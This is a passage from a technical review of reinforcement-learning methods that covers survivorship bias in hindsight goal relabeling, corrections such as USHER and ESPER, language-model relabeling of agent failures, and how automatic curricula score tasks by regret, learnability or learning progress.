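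The replacement goal can be a state other than the final one. The version that worked best picks k random states from later in the same attempt, with k = 4 or 8. With k = 4, each original sample has four relabeled copies, so 80% of the training samples are relabeled. Performance fell when k rose above 8 because too little of the data then used goals the agent had been given.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested HER on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot out of reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. Without relabeling, the underlying algorithm learned none of the three tasks, and adding a count-based exploration bonus produced only some progress on sliding. With HER, it learned all three almost perfectly. They then moved the lifting policy to a physical robot, where it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. After they retrained it with small errors added to its observations,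 it succeeded in all 5.

They also tried rewarding the arm for bringing the object closer to its target. No version of that reward worked, with or without HER. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, because pushing it in the wrong direction reduced the reward. The success-or-failure rule avoids this problem, and relabeling makes the rule usable. HER remains the standard way to relabel goals of this kind, according to *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026).

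### Two theorems about relabeling

HER picks the new goal based on how the attempt turned out. Blier and Ollivier (2021) proved in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* that this does no harm in a *deterministic* environment. In such an environment, a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state, so choosing a goal to fit the outcome cannot favour lucky outcomes. If the agent can reach every goal from every starting state, HER's average update moves Q towards the correct target, and an agent that already has the correct values keeps them on average.

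This helps explain HER's success with simulated robot arms. It doesn't guarantee that a neural network will find the correct values in a reasonable time, or that the agent will try the actions it needs to learn about.

The other theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and goals, plus an added action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there for the rest of the attempt. If HER's value estimates converge, they are too high for this action, for every goal and from every state in which the agent can still move. Relabeling treats whichever state the agent lands in as the goal, so the jump looks like a good way to reach it.

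When bad luck can keep an agent from a goal, hindsight relabeling assigns that goal only to attempts in which the bad luck didn't happen. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) describes this as survivorship bias. In one of the paper's simulations, a car trained with hindsight experience replay (HER) learned to run a red light.

### The jump in numbers

Suppose that the jump leads to one of 10 states with equal probability, and that the designer's goals are the same 10 states, each used equally often. The agent tries the jump equally often whatever its goal, and 80% of samples are relabeled. Consider the samples of the jump whose goal is state 7:

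- Relabeled samples have this goal whenever the agent landed there, which makes up 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of all jump samples. Every one is a success.
- Original samples have this goal a tenth of the time, which makes up 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Only a tenth of these are successes, or 0.002.

apparent success rate = (0.08 + 0.002) ÷ (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.82

The true rate is 0.10. If reaching the goal earns 1 and γ = 0.9, the jump seems to be worth 0.9 × 0.82 ≈ 0.74. A route that is certain to reach the goal in four steps is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. The agent therefore prefers the jump, which is really worth 0.09. (The example assumes that the jump is available only at the start. Otherwise its inflated value would also raise the value of states along the certain route.)

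The size of the error depends on how much of the data is relabeled:

| Share of samples relabeled | Apparent success rate | Apparent value | Shortest certain route that looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 23 steps |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 7 steps |
| 80% (k = 4) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 3 steps |
| 89% (k = 8) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 3 steps |

Making lucky successes rarer hardly lowers the apparent success rate. With 1,000 landing states instead of 10, the true rate falls to 0.001, but the apparent rate is still 0.80 because every relabeled sample still counts as a success.

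The theorem proves only that HER overrates the jump, and the table shows that the agent may still choose a guaranteed route if it is short enough. But the bias did make HER fail when Blier and Ollivier tested agents in a continuous space whose edges wrap around, with a freezing jump added. The HER agent learned to jump every time, while the same kind of learning without relabeling succeeded. In a version with six dimensions and no jump, the method without relabeling learned nothing because it almost never came across a reward. HER was the most efficient method wherever it could learn, so dropping it can slow learning or prevent it.

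### Asking for a high return

The same mistake affects agents that take a target return as input instead of a goal. A *Decision Transformer*, for example, trains on records of past behaviour to predict the next action from the situation and the return that the attempt went on to earn. The user then asks for a high return to get good behaviour. This method treats every record as a demonstration of how to earn the return it got, even if that return came from luck.

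Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate the problem with a choice between a safe action and two gambles. The safe action always earns 1. One of the gambles earns 1 half the time, but its losses are so large that it averages −2.5. The records contain all three actions equally often. Among the records that earned exactly 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took this gamble. An agent asked for a return of 1 copies those proportions, so its average return is

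⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. The gamble's losses appear only in records with other returns, so an agent aiming for a return of 1 never takes them into account.

Paster and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, such an agent can reliably get the outcome the user asks for if and only if knowing that outcome gives no information about how the environment's random events turned out. The gamble's average return meets this condition, but a return of 1 does not, because it occurs only when the gamble succeeds.

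Their method, ESPER, therefore replaces each record's return with an average. One network sorts the records into groups, and a second uses the groups to predict the environment's next state. Training penalizes any grouping that improves the second network's predictions, since such a grouping contains information about luck. ESPER then labels each record with the average return of its group. In the gambling example, records of the same action can share a group, so the gamble gets the label −2.5 even when its return was 1. An agent asked for a return of 1 then takes the safe action.

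ESPER scored the full 1.0 in this task, compared with −0.02 for the Decision Transformer. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, ESPER reached the target tile in 81% of games, compared with 57% for the Decision Transformer. But ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and training its two networks against each other is sensitive to settings. It can also produce different groups from one run to the next.

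### Correcting relabeled goals

*ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018), an early correction to HER, multiplies original and relabeled rewards by different weights so that the relabeled rewards are larger. If failure normally earns −1 per step, an original failure might count as −2 and a relabeled one as −0.5. This made learning faster in two simulated robot tasks, although ordinary HER sometimes caught up. Lanka and Wu set the weights by hand.

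ARCHER addresses a different bias from the one in the theorem. Lanka and Wu are concerned that the agent might not have chosen the same actions if it had been given the new goal from the start. They use larger rewards to push the policy towards those actions, whether the outcome came from skill or luck. In the jump example, 0.08 of the 0.082 apparent successes are relabeled, so larger relabeled rewards would make the jump look even better.

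Schramm and colleagues' method, USHER, corrects for luck by giving each sample a weight. It draws a share α of its replacement goals at random and the rest from states the attempt reached. The weight is

W = f(g | s, a) ÷ [α·f(g | s, a) + (1 − α)·f(g | s′)]

Here f(g | s, a) is the probability, before the action's outcome is known, that relabeling will pick goal g, and f(g | s′) is the same probability once the next state is known. A neural network estimates both. If the outcome made relabeling much more likely to pick g, the sample gets less weight.

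With α = 0.5, the weighting restores the jump's true success rate exactly. Before the jump, f is 0.1. It becomes 1 if the agent lands on the goal and 0 if it lands elsewhere. Successes make up 55% of the samples and get a weight of 0.18, while failures make up 45% and get a weight of 2. The weighted shares are therefore 0.10 for successes and 0.90 for failures.

Large weights make training unstable, so USHER limits them to between 1/(1 + c) and 1 + c. Schramm and colleagues got the best results with c around 0.3, which brings back some of the bias. In the example, the jump would again seem to succeed 42% of the time. They found the bias from this limit negligible in most of their environments when c was above 1.

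In simulation, a mobile robot had to throw a ball to a target, with a 50% chance of wind. It succeeded 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with HER. A physical wheeled robot whose shorter path might be blocked reached 6 of 10 goals with USHER and 4 of 10 with HER, too few trials to tell which method is better. USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER. Its proof also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant, but the wind was hidden in the throwing task.

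Schramm and colleagues also argue that the proof behind an earlier method, Bias-Corrected HER, is mistaken. It assumes the next state is independent of the goal, but relabeling picks the goal from the states that followed.

Blier and Ollivier's alternative, δ-DQN, raises the value of each state for the goal it already satisfies, then spreads that value backwards using goals drawn independently of the attempt. Because the outcome doesn't affect which goals it draws, lucky outcomes get no extra credit. But its learning is noisier, and it failed to learn to push a box with a simulated arm, a task that HER solved.

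Another option is to train on every goal, including those the attempt missed. One jump would then count as a success for one goal and a failure for nine, which gives the correct rate of 0.10. Matthews and colleagues do this to learn more from each step rather than to remove the bias. Their network outputs values for all goals at once, so training on 512 goals in the survival game Craftax was only 34% slower than training on one. Relabeling every sample 512 times would have been 264 times slower than that. But the method needs a fixed list of goals and a rule for checking each one. It also did worse on some easy goals because one network had to represent all 512, so the researchers trained a second network alongside it to fix this.

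### Relabeling in words

A robot's sensors can measure where a box ended up. When the goal is a written request, relabeling requires working out which request the attempt satisfied, and the answer may be wrong.

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, uses language models for this. Suppose an agent looking for a supplier below a price cap compares seven suppliers and picks one just above it. The run fails, but it would be a good answer to a request with a higher cap. AgentHER processes such runs in four stages:

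1. A detector classifies the failure and discards runs with serious flaws, such as invented observations.
2. An extractor lists what the run achieved, using only facts that appear in the agent's observations.
3. One language model writes a request that the run satisfies, and a second model, from a different developer, checks it.
4. A program turns the request and the unchanged run into training data.

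Human annotators then judged a sample of the accepted labels on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. The share of invalid labels was 5.9% with one judge (about 10 of 169) and 2.9% with two (about 4 of 137). These counts are small, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. When the same model served as both judges, the share was 4.4%, so a different model caught errors that the same model missed on a second pass. On a second benchmark, ToolBench, the share fell from 7.7% with one judge to 4.0% with two.

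Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, completed 17.8% of unseen WebArena tasks after training on successful runs alone. Adding failed runs relabeled with two judges raised this to 26.5%, compared with 25.7% when using one judge. Removing the confidence threshold had a larger effect, raising the share of bad labels to 15% and lowering success to 22.3%. Relabeling 3,000 runs with two judges cost about $3. Strict checking discards usable data, since annotators found that 39% of the rejected labels were valid.

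A valid label can still reward luck, because the judges check only whether the run satisfies the request, not whether the agent could do it again. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) add a practical test by running the agent again on the rewritten task. This turned roughly half of the failing runs into passing ones. The rest may have had bad labels or succeeded by luck the first time. In the jump example, a rerun would succeed only one time in ten, although a single rerun can also be lucky.

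### Relabeling a robot's failures during training

In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to robots controlled by *vision-language-action* models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained the models with GRPO, the method from Wang's experiment that scores each attempt against others in its group. If all the attempts in a group fail, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

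Learning from Hindsight (LfH) picks one of the failed attempts at random. A vision-language model watches the video, with a list of the objects in the scene, and either writes an instruction that fits what the robot did or answers "Nothing". It then judges every attempt in the group against the new instruction and gives 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if it is unsure. The robot's model trains on both sets of scores:

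total objective = original objective + λ·min(hindsight objective, c)

The weight λ makes the two parts roughly equal in size, and the cap c limits the influence of bad labels. The original task always stays in the objective.

Judging the whole group also reduces the credit for luck, although Xu and colleagues do it to keep the scores comparable. If eight attempts all used the random jump, the one that supplied the new goal would succeed automatically, but each of the other seven would have a 10% chance. The jump would appear to work about 21% of the time instead of 82%.

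LfH relabels a group if its average success is below 0.8, which includes groups with six successes in eight attempts. This threshold worked better than relabeling all groups or only those in which every attempt failed.

On a physical robot arm, the only test task was to put a green container in a bowl. The model had never succeeded at it, and often grabbed a roll of tape whatever the instruction was. After 160 attempts, it succeeded 56% of the time with LfH and 22% with GRPO alone. In simulations, which covered many more tasks, LfH matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the attempts.

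Several ablations suggest that the gain comes from matching instructions to behaviour. Rewording the original instruction helped only slightly, as did having the vision-language model rescore attempts at the original task. Random rewards also achieved little, so LfH does more than give the algorithm differences in reward to learn from. Removing the object list, the "Nothing" answer or the "unsure" answer reduced the gains, while switching to a much smaller vision-language model preserved most of them.

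LfH still has a bias related to the one that concerned Lanka and Wu. The robot chose its actions under the old instruction, but the algorithm trains it under the new one. The exact correction compares how probable each action is under the two instructions and multiplies these ratios over all the steps so far. Over a long attempt, the product shrinks to almost zero. For example, a ratio of 0.94 at each of 400 steps gives a product of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. In the robot data, the median product was even smaller, and 10% of the products accounted for 69% of the total weight. Training with the exact correction did worse than GRPO without relabeling.

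Xu and colleagues therefore use only the ratio for the current step, which had a median of 0.94. This does not account for the possibility that the robot would never have reached the same situation under the new instruction. Learning is more stable but no longer guaranteed to be right on average.

### Correct labels for goals nobody asked for

Even when an attempt is correctly labeled with a new goal, that goal may not be one anyone wants. The new goals come from what the agent already does, so most of them reflect its most common habits. If nine in ten failed attempts end with the tape in the bowl, nine in ten of the new examples may be about tape. The agent could keep getting better at handling tape without getting better at moving the container, which is what its designers want.

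In principle this need not do any harm, because a goal-conditioned policy can learn to fetch the tape when asked for tape and the container when asked for the container. But practice with unwanted goals can use up training time, or the agent may start to ignore the instruction and do what it has practised most. The first problem would be crowding out, because the relabeled successes are real but take the place of progress on the task. Ding's checks only partly guard against this, because they require the new request to sound natural for a user and be about as complex as the original, but don't require that anyone has asked for it.

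Some results show that performance depends on the balance between original and relabeled data. HER did worse when k rose above 8, and LfH did worse when it relabeled every group. Xu and colleagues also tested a method that only imitates relabeled attempts. After 20 training steps, it succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for LfH. However, that method differs from LfH in more than its goals, and none of these results shows an agent drifting towards a particular habit.

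The most direct evidence is against drift. In one simulation, the robot had to close a microwave but often handled a mug instead, and LfH turned such attempts into examples of tasks like putting the mug inside. If training on these examples had strengthened the habit, the robot should have kept reaching for the mug. By the end of training, it never did so when told to close the microwave, and it closed the microwave 94% of the time. With GRPO alone, the robot still repeatedly approached the mug after 40 training steps. When the researchers shuffled the new instructions among groups, LfH's success fell to zero, so its success depended on instructions that matched what the robot had done.

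LfH kept rewarding the original task, which probably helped. An agent that grabbed the mug when told to close the microwave still scored 0 on the original task. AgentHER has a weaker safeguard. Part of its training data pairs each run with both the original request and the relabeled one, and marks the relabeled one as the better match. This should discourage the agent from giving the same answer to the original request. Removing these pairs lowered success from 26.5% to 24.0%.

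Ding also checked whether relabeling narrowed the range of goals. Of the 18 task types Ding identified, the relabeled goals covered 14 and the successful runs covered 11. The mix of relabeled goals differed noticeably from the original mix. Ding takes this as a sign that the new goals complement the old ones, but the difference also measures how far the training data has moved from what users asked for.

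Repeating the process brought smaller and smaller gains. Success rose from 26.5% after the first round to 27.9% and then 28.2%, while the share of failures that AgentHER could relabel fell from 71.5% to 66.0%. Ding attributes the slowdown to a better agent failing in ways that are harder to relabel. Drift towards tasks the agent had already mastered could also produce it, although success never fell. Ding advises users of the method to watch for drift in their own data. The count of task types cannot show whether drift occurred, because it covers only the first round, when the failed runs came from GPT-3.5 rather than the agent in training.

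## Automatic curricula that choose the wrong tasks

An automatic curriculum chooses each task before the agent attempts it, unlike hindsight relabeling, which changes the goal afterwards. If the curriculum chooses the wrong tasks, the agent can learn all of them and still be bad at what the designer wants, even if the reward within each task is right.

### How a teacher scores tasks

Researchers call one common version of this *unsupervised environment design*. A *level* is one particular version of an environment, such as a maze with its walls, start and goal in fixed places. A program called the *teacher* supplies levels, and an agent called the *student* trains on them. Training repeats three steps:

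1. The teacher generates some levels or picks them from a store.
2. The student attempts the levels and updates its policy.
3. The teacher scores each level by how useful it seems for learning, and uses the scores to choose the next levels.

Ideally, the score would be the improvement that a level brings on the tasks the designer cares about. Measuring this directly would mean training a copy of the student on each level and testing it every time, so teachers use cheaper proxies:

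- *Difficulty* is how often the student fails.
- *Learning progress* is how much the student's success rate has changed recently.
- *Regret* is the difference between the best achievable return on a level and the return the student gets.
- *Learnability* is p(1−p), where p is the student's success rate.

The table works out these scores for five kinds of level, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

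| Level | Difficulty | Learning progress | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half mastered (success rose from 40% to 50%) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solvable, but never solved so far | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decided by a coin flip during play | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Difficulty is the worst measure for choosing levels, because impossible levels score highest. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) note in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that teachers rewarded for the student's failures tend to choose such levels. Regret is the only one of the four measures that separates hard levels from impossible ones, but calculating it requires knowing the best achievable return.

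### Three ways to use regret

If the teacher looks for the levels with the highest regret and the student tries to reduce it, until neither can do better by changing its own behaviour, the student's worst-case regret is guaranteed to be as low as any policy can make it. This property is called *minimax regret*. If a single policy can do well everywhere, the student can solve every solvable level. Minimax regret may also help prevent agents from learning the wrong goal.

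PAIRED, a method from 2020, estimates regret by training two students. The teacher builds a level, both students attempt it, and the teacher's reward is the second student's return minus the first's. If the second student earns 0.9 and the first 0.4, the estimated regret is 0.5. On an impossible level both earn 0, so the teacher gets no reward for building one.

The teacher can also raise this difference without finding anything useful for the first student to learn. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) reports that in a car-racing simulation, the PAIRED teacher often exploited this by producing simple tracks that happened to favour the second student. Adding a store of earlier levels for the students to replay made the tracks more complex again.

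*Prioritized level replay* generates levels at random instead of training a teacher to build them. It estimates the student's regret on each level and stores the levels with the highest estimates. The student then trains on levels from this store. In the "robust" version, the student trains only on stored levels, and the method uses its attempts at new random levels only to score them.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) added level editing in a method called ACCEL, which starts with simple levels such as empty rooms. After the student trains on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few random changes, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps the new version if its estimated regret is high. Over many rounds, the mazes become complicated. On mazes the students had never seen, ACCEL's solve rate, averaged over the middle half of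 the results, was close to 100%, while level replay's stayed below 80%.

Editing relies on small changes to a level causing only small changes in its regret. Otherwise a good level would be no better a starting point than a random one.

### Regret that the student cannot reduce

Beukman and colleagues describe a teacher that has access to the true regret but still chooses badly between two kinds of level. In a *T-maze*, the student walks to a junction and turns left or right without seeing which side the goal is on. The student gets 1 for turning the correct way and −1 for turning the wrong way. In an ordinary maze, it gets 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

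A student that always turned left would have a regret of 0 when the goal was on the left and 2 when it was on the right. It minimizes its worst-case regret by turning each way half the time. It then earns 0 on average, while a policy suited to the particular maze would earn 1, so its regret is 1.0 on both versions. Its regret on an ordinary maze is at most 0.9. The teacher therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, where the student has nothing left to learn, and the student may never learn to solve ordinary mazes. The researchers call this *regret stagnation*.

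The guarantee still holds, because the worst-case regret of 1.0 is the lowest possible. But a student that solves every ordinary maze has the same worst-case regret as one that solves none, so the teacher's objective does not favor the first. The student could learn ordinary mazes without getting worse at T-mazes, since it can tell the two apart.

Beukman and colleagues developed ReMiDi, a method that trains in rounds. The first round uses the levels with the highest regret, as before. ReMiDi then keeps the student's behaviour fixed in every situation that those levels produce, removes levels that look the same to the student, and trains on the levels with the highest regret among the rest. They proved that, if every round reaches its stable outcome, the student keeps its original worst-case guarantee, and no round raises the student's worst-case regret on the remaining levels.

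In practice, ReMiDi ran each round for a fixed number of steps and used only a few rounds. It used the same student network in every round and updated it only on the parts of an attempt that differed from earlier levels. This preserves old behaviour only approximately, because any update to a shared network can affect everything it does.

They compared ReMiDi with robust level replay, giving both the true regret:

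- **Mazes.** With T-mazes available, level replay trained almost entirely on them and did poorly on unseen ordinary mazes. ReMiDi moved on after the first round and did better.
- **Levers.** The student had to find the right lever among 64. On some levels it could see the answer. On others it could not, and the rewards and penalties were ten times as large. Both methods found a hidden answer about once in 64 tries, which is the best possible. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi always pulled the right lever, while level replay's student was still guessing.
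- **Robots.** Some levels asked a simulated robot to walk, and others asked it to guess an arbitrary action. When tested on walking, a four-legged robot scored 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with level replay. ReMiDi also won with three other robot bodies.

In another maze experiment, the teacher could blindfold the student. Level replay trained its student almost entirely on blindfolded levels. That student still solved many of the ordinary test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi's, so practice on the wrong levels can carry over to the intended ones.

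Beukman and colleagues say they designed these tests to contain regret that no student could reduce, and that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that existing methods estimate regret too inaccurately to reliably select the levels where it is highest.

### Estimates that favour levels the student can already solve

Level replay usually relies on one of two estimates. Both use the student's value function V, its own prediction of the return still to come. *Positive value loss* (PVL) averages the amounts by which things turned out better than predicted, and counts disappointments as 0. *Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) compares the best return the student has ever had on the level, R_max, with its predictions at each of the T steps:

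MaxMC = (1/T) · Σ [R_max − V(x_t)]

Suppose a level is solvable but the student has never solved it. Its true regret is 1, as in the table, so it has the most room for improvement. But R_max is 0, so MaxMC is at most 0 unless the student predicts a negative return. PVL is also low, because the student never does better than it expected.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) measured how well the estimates work in JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot senses obstacles with a laser scanner and has to reach a goal. They took the best student trained by level replay with MaxMC and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. Then they ran the student on these levels again and compared the scores.

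MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that mastered levels often scored about the same as half-mastered ones. The researchers suspect that the student's value predictions cause this, because the student sees only a small part of its surroundings. In a version with several robots, the established methods did no better than choosing levels at random.

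Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), tests the student on random levels and stores those with the highest p(1−p). Here p is the chance that the student succeeds, which gives it a success to learn from, and 1−p is its room to improve. By default, SFL stores the best 1,000 of 5,000 levels, trains for 50 updates on an even mix of stored and random levels, and then builds a new store.

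To test the students, Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 random solvable levels and found the ones on which each student did worst. They then retested each student on those levels so that a few unlucky attempts would not distort the result. In single-robot JaxNav, all methods had similar average success over the full set, but SFL did clearly better on the worst levels. In standard mazes, most methods were about equal on a hand-designed test, but SFL did better on the worst levels.

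One comparison suggests that the problem is the estimates of regret, not regret itself. In single-robot JaxNav, a teacher that chose levels by the student's failure rate matched SFL when it was limited to levels known to be solvable, where failure rate is close to true regret. Without that limit it did badly, because it chose impossible levels.

SFL's extra attempts take computing time, although fast simulators reduce it. Rutherford and colleagues also limit the method to deterministic environments in which every attempt either succeeds or fails.

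### Hard levels that learnability overlooks

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out that learnability is 0 for any level the student does not yet solve, including levels that are hard but feasible. A teacher that ranks levels by learnability will therefore not choose such a level until the student has solved it at least once, perhaps after practice on easier levels.

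This matters most when a small change makes a level much harder. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) adds a key and a locked door to the usual mazes. In most random layouts, the student can walk around the door and ignore the key. In a few, the door blocks the only route, so the student has to fetch the key first. The test measures this skill, and moving one wall can turn an easy maze into one that requires it, which fits poorly with ACCEL's assumption.

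Mead and colleagues proposed a new estimate of regret, *maximised negative advantage* (MNA). It compares the highest return the student predicted during an attempt with the return it actually got. If the student predicts a return of 0.2 at the start and 0.9 when it reaches the door with the key, and then wanders off and fails, MNA gives a regret of about 0.9. PVL would ignore the lost opportunity.

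On hand-designed mazes that required the key, level replay did extremely poorly with MaxMC or PVL and far better with MNA. SFL also did poorly, and Mead and colleagues suggest that this is because its score depends only on whether an attempt succeeded, not on what happened along the way. Like SFL, however, MNA gives a score of 0 to any level the student has never solved. Mead and colleagues added this rule because an overconfident value function could otherwise give impossible levels a high score.

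They also trained a teacher that builds each maze while the student explores it, so that the teacher learns which parts made the level useful. This teacher beat the others in the key mazes, and its lead grew with maze size, but training took about four times as long.

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, improved the estimate in another way. They added the error of a model that predicts what the student will observe next:

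estimated regret = PVL + α × average prediction error

TRACED also prioritized levels where training was followed by a drop in the student's estimated regret on other levels. On 12 unseen mazes, its average solve rate was 22% higher than ACCEL's after the same number of updates. It also outperformed ACCEL on six unseen terrains for a simulated two-legged walker.

The new term is the original curiosity bonus, used to choose levels instead of actions. With the term's weight α set to 1, the student solved 70% of the unseen mazes, but with α = 100 it solved only 7%. Without the term it solved 60%. The difference between 60% and 70% is within the variation between runs, so the harm from too large a weight is clearer than the benefit from a moderate one. A level with a noisy TV would also keep a high prediction error throughout training.

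### A coin flip looks like a half-learned skill

A game of pure chance can fool learnability as well. The formula can be rewritten as

p(1−p) = 0.25 − (p − 0.5)²

so the score reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the student succeeds half the time. If a fair coin decides the outcome of a level, p is 0.5 whatever the student does. The level gets the same score as one that the student has half mastered. As the student improves on the second level, the score drops to 0.16 at 80% success and 0.09 at 90%. The coin flip stays at 0.25, so it can end up at the top of the list.

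In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) acknowledge that their own method, which uses the score, would keep over-selecting levels whose success rate stays near 0.5 through chance.

A similar calculation shows that the regret estimates don't solve the problem. Suppose the student knows that its chance in a one-step coin flip is 0.5, so that its value function is exactly right:

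- With PVL, it does 0.5 better than predicted when it wins, and losses count as 0. The average is 0.25.
- With MaxMC, its best return is 1 and its prediction is 0.5, so the score is 0.5.
- With MNA, it loses prospects worth 0.5 whenever the coin goes against it. The average is 0.25.

The true regret is 0 because no policy could do better. These estimates fail for the same reason as the original curiosity bonus, which never falls to zero where outcomes are random.

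A teacher that selects tasks by learnability can also favor T-mazes. A student that turns at random succeeds half the time, so a T-maze scores 0.25, while an ordinary maze that the student solves one time in ten scores 0.09. Replacing regret with learnability therefore does not always prevent stagnation.

### Levels written by a language model

Mitsides and colleagues' method, DiCode, trains a student agent to play the survival game Craftax on levels that a language model writes as computer code. In Craftax, the student must gather resources, make tools and fight its way down through a series of floors. Each new level starts from an earlier one, which DiCode picks by learnability from the levels the student solves at least half the time. DiCode gives the language model, Qwen3-235B, a description of the earlier level and the student's success rates, and the model writes a variation. One level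 might give the student a workbench and spare iron so that it can practise making armour, and a later level might take them away.

The student always spends at least 20% of its training in the full game. This limits how far the curriculum can drift from the target and gives the language model feedback on the student's performance in the full game.

The student could also distort the teacher's score. Craftax gives frequent rewards for simple things like eating, and without an extra incentive, students collected these and ignored the level's own goal. Their low success rate then made the level look too hard, even though they were not trying to solve it. DiCode therefore ends a level when the student reaches the goal and gives a bonus of at least twice the student's recent average return in the full game.

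After two billion steps, DiCode's students averaged 48.55 points in 1,024 unseen worlds of the full game, compared with 41.59 for the strongest alternative. They made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15%. They defeated gnome warriors in 15% of episodes and gnome archers in 11%, while no other method's students defeated either.

Other comparisons show how much of this came from the score:

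| Version | Average return in the full game |
|---|---|
| DiCode | 48.55 |
| Earlier level picked at random | 46.44 |
| Language model may change only the goal | 42.82 |
| Language model sees neither an earlier level nor the student's results | 41.12 |

Choosing by learnability accounts for about two of the seven points gained. Most of the rest depended on letting the language model reshape the levels in response to the student's results. But when DiCode picked earlier levels at random, success against both kinds of gnome fell below 1%, so choosing by learnability mattered a lot for the hardest skills.

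Mitsides and colleagues also report that the student's success rate on its training levels stayed around 0.5, which they take as a sign that the difficulty was right. But a curriculum of coin flips would produce the same rate. The results in the full game are much better evidence, because chance alone could not have raised them. The researchers argue that success in their levels depends mostly on skill, which partly protects against this problem. For cases where success doesn't depend mostly on skill, they suggest adding learning progress to the score.

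### Predicting learning progress

Choosing tasks by learning progress avoids the coin flip in principle, because its success rate never changes. It also avoids impossible tasks, whose success rate stays at 0. But learning progress is hard to measure when there are thousands of tasks and the student attempts most of them rarely or never.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a language-model agent to predict its own progress. A copy of the agent's language model reads a goal and estimates C(g), the probability that the agent will achieve it. It learns from the results of recent attempts. MAGELLAN also keeps older versions of this estimator and compares them with the current one:

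progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

The agent picks goals in proportion to the absolute value of its estimated learning progress, apart from a share picked at random. Goals the agent is forgetting therefore also get more practice. Because the estimator takes the goal's text as input, an attempt at growing one plant also updates its predictions for other plants.

Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text game in which the agent picks up objects and combines them to grow plants and animals. Of 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because the scene lacked something the agent needed. Another 16% involved only picking things up, while growing carnivores, the hardest skill, made up 0.1%. They reported success separately for each kind of possible goal. Separate reporting matters because an agent that could only pick things up would already achieve four-fifths of the possible goals.

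MAGELLAN's agent reached at least 90% success on all four kinds of goal within 500,000 attempts. No other method did so without help from experts. A method that tracked each goal separately never mastered the carnivore goals. One that tracked expert-defined groups of goals learned faster than MAGELLAN, but the experts had put all the impossible goals in a separate group, which helped the method avoid them.

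The agent needs some random goals because progress is 0 on a skill it has never managed, so its first success has to come by chance. Only one random goal in a thousand involves a carnivore. The expert groups made a first success much easier, because picking a group at random selects the carnivores far more often.

On unseen goals, MAGELLAN's predictions of success were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the method that tracked goals separately. For carnivores, MAGELLAN's error was 0.30 and the simpler method's was 0, because that method predicts failure on every new goal and its agent failed on all the carnivores. Accurate predictions of an agent's success therefore don't show that the agent is capable.

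Little-Zoo is deterministic, so these results don't show how MAGELLAN would handle coin flips. Chance can still create apparent progress when the estimate comes from few attempts. If an agent compares its average over 10 coin flips with its average over the previous 10, the two differ by about 0.18 on average, which is more than the 0.10 gain on a skill that has improved from 50% to 60%. With 100 flips in each group, the difference shrinks to about 0.06. These differences don't cancel out over time because progress is measured as an absolute value. MAGELLAN may reduce the problem by learning from similar goals together.

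All of the newer methods were tested on more than the teacher's own score, but the tests differ in how close they come to what a designer wants:

| Method | Score for choosing tasks | Test of the student |
|---|---|---|
| SFL (2024) | Learnability | Worst cases among 10,000 random levels, and hand-designed levels |
| TRACED (2025) | Estimated regret with prediction error, and benefit to other levels | 12 unseen mazes and 6 unseen terrains |
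| MAGELLAN (2025) | Absolute learning progress | Success on each kind of training goal, and predictions on unseen goals |
| MNA (2026) | Estimated regret | Hand-designed mazes, including some that require a key |
| DiCode (2026) | Learnability | Unseen worlds of the full target game |

### Practice that teaches the wrong odds

A curriculum can also choose useful levels and still mislead the student about how common they are. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to cope with black ice. Ice is rare and hard to see, so a sensible curriculum would include a lot of it. But a car that has trained mostly on icy roads may overestimate how common ice is and drive very slowly in good weather.

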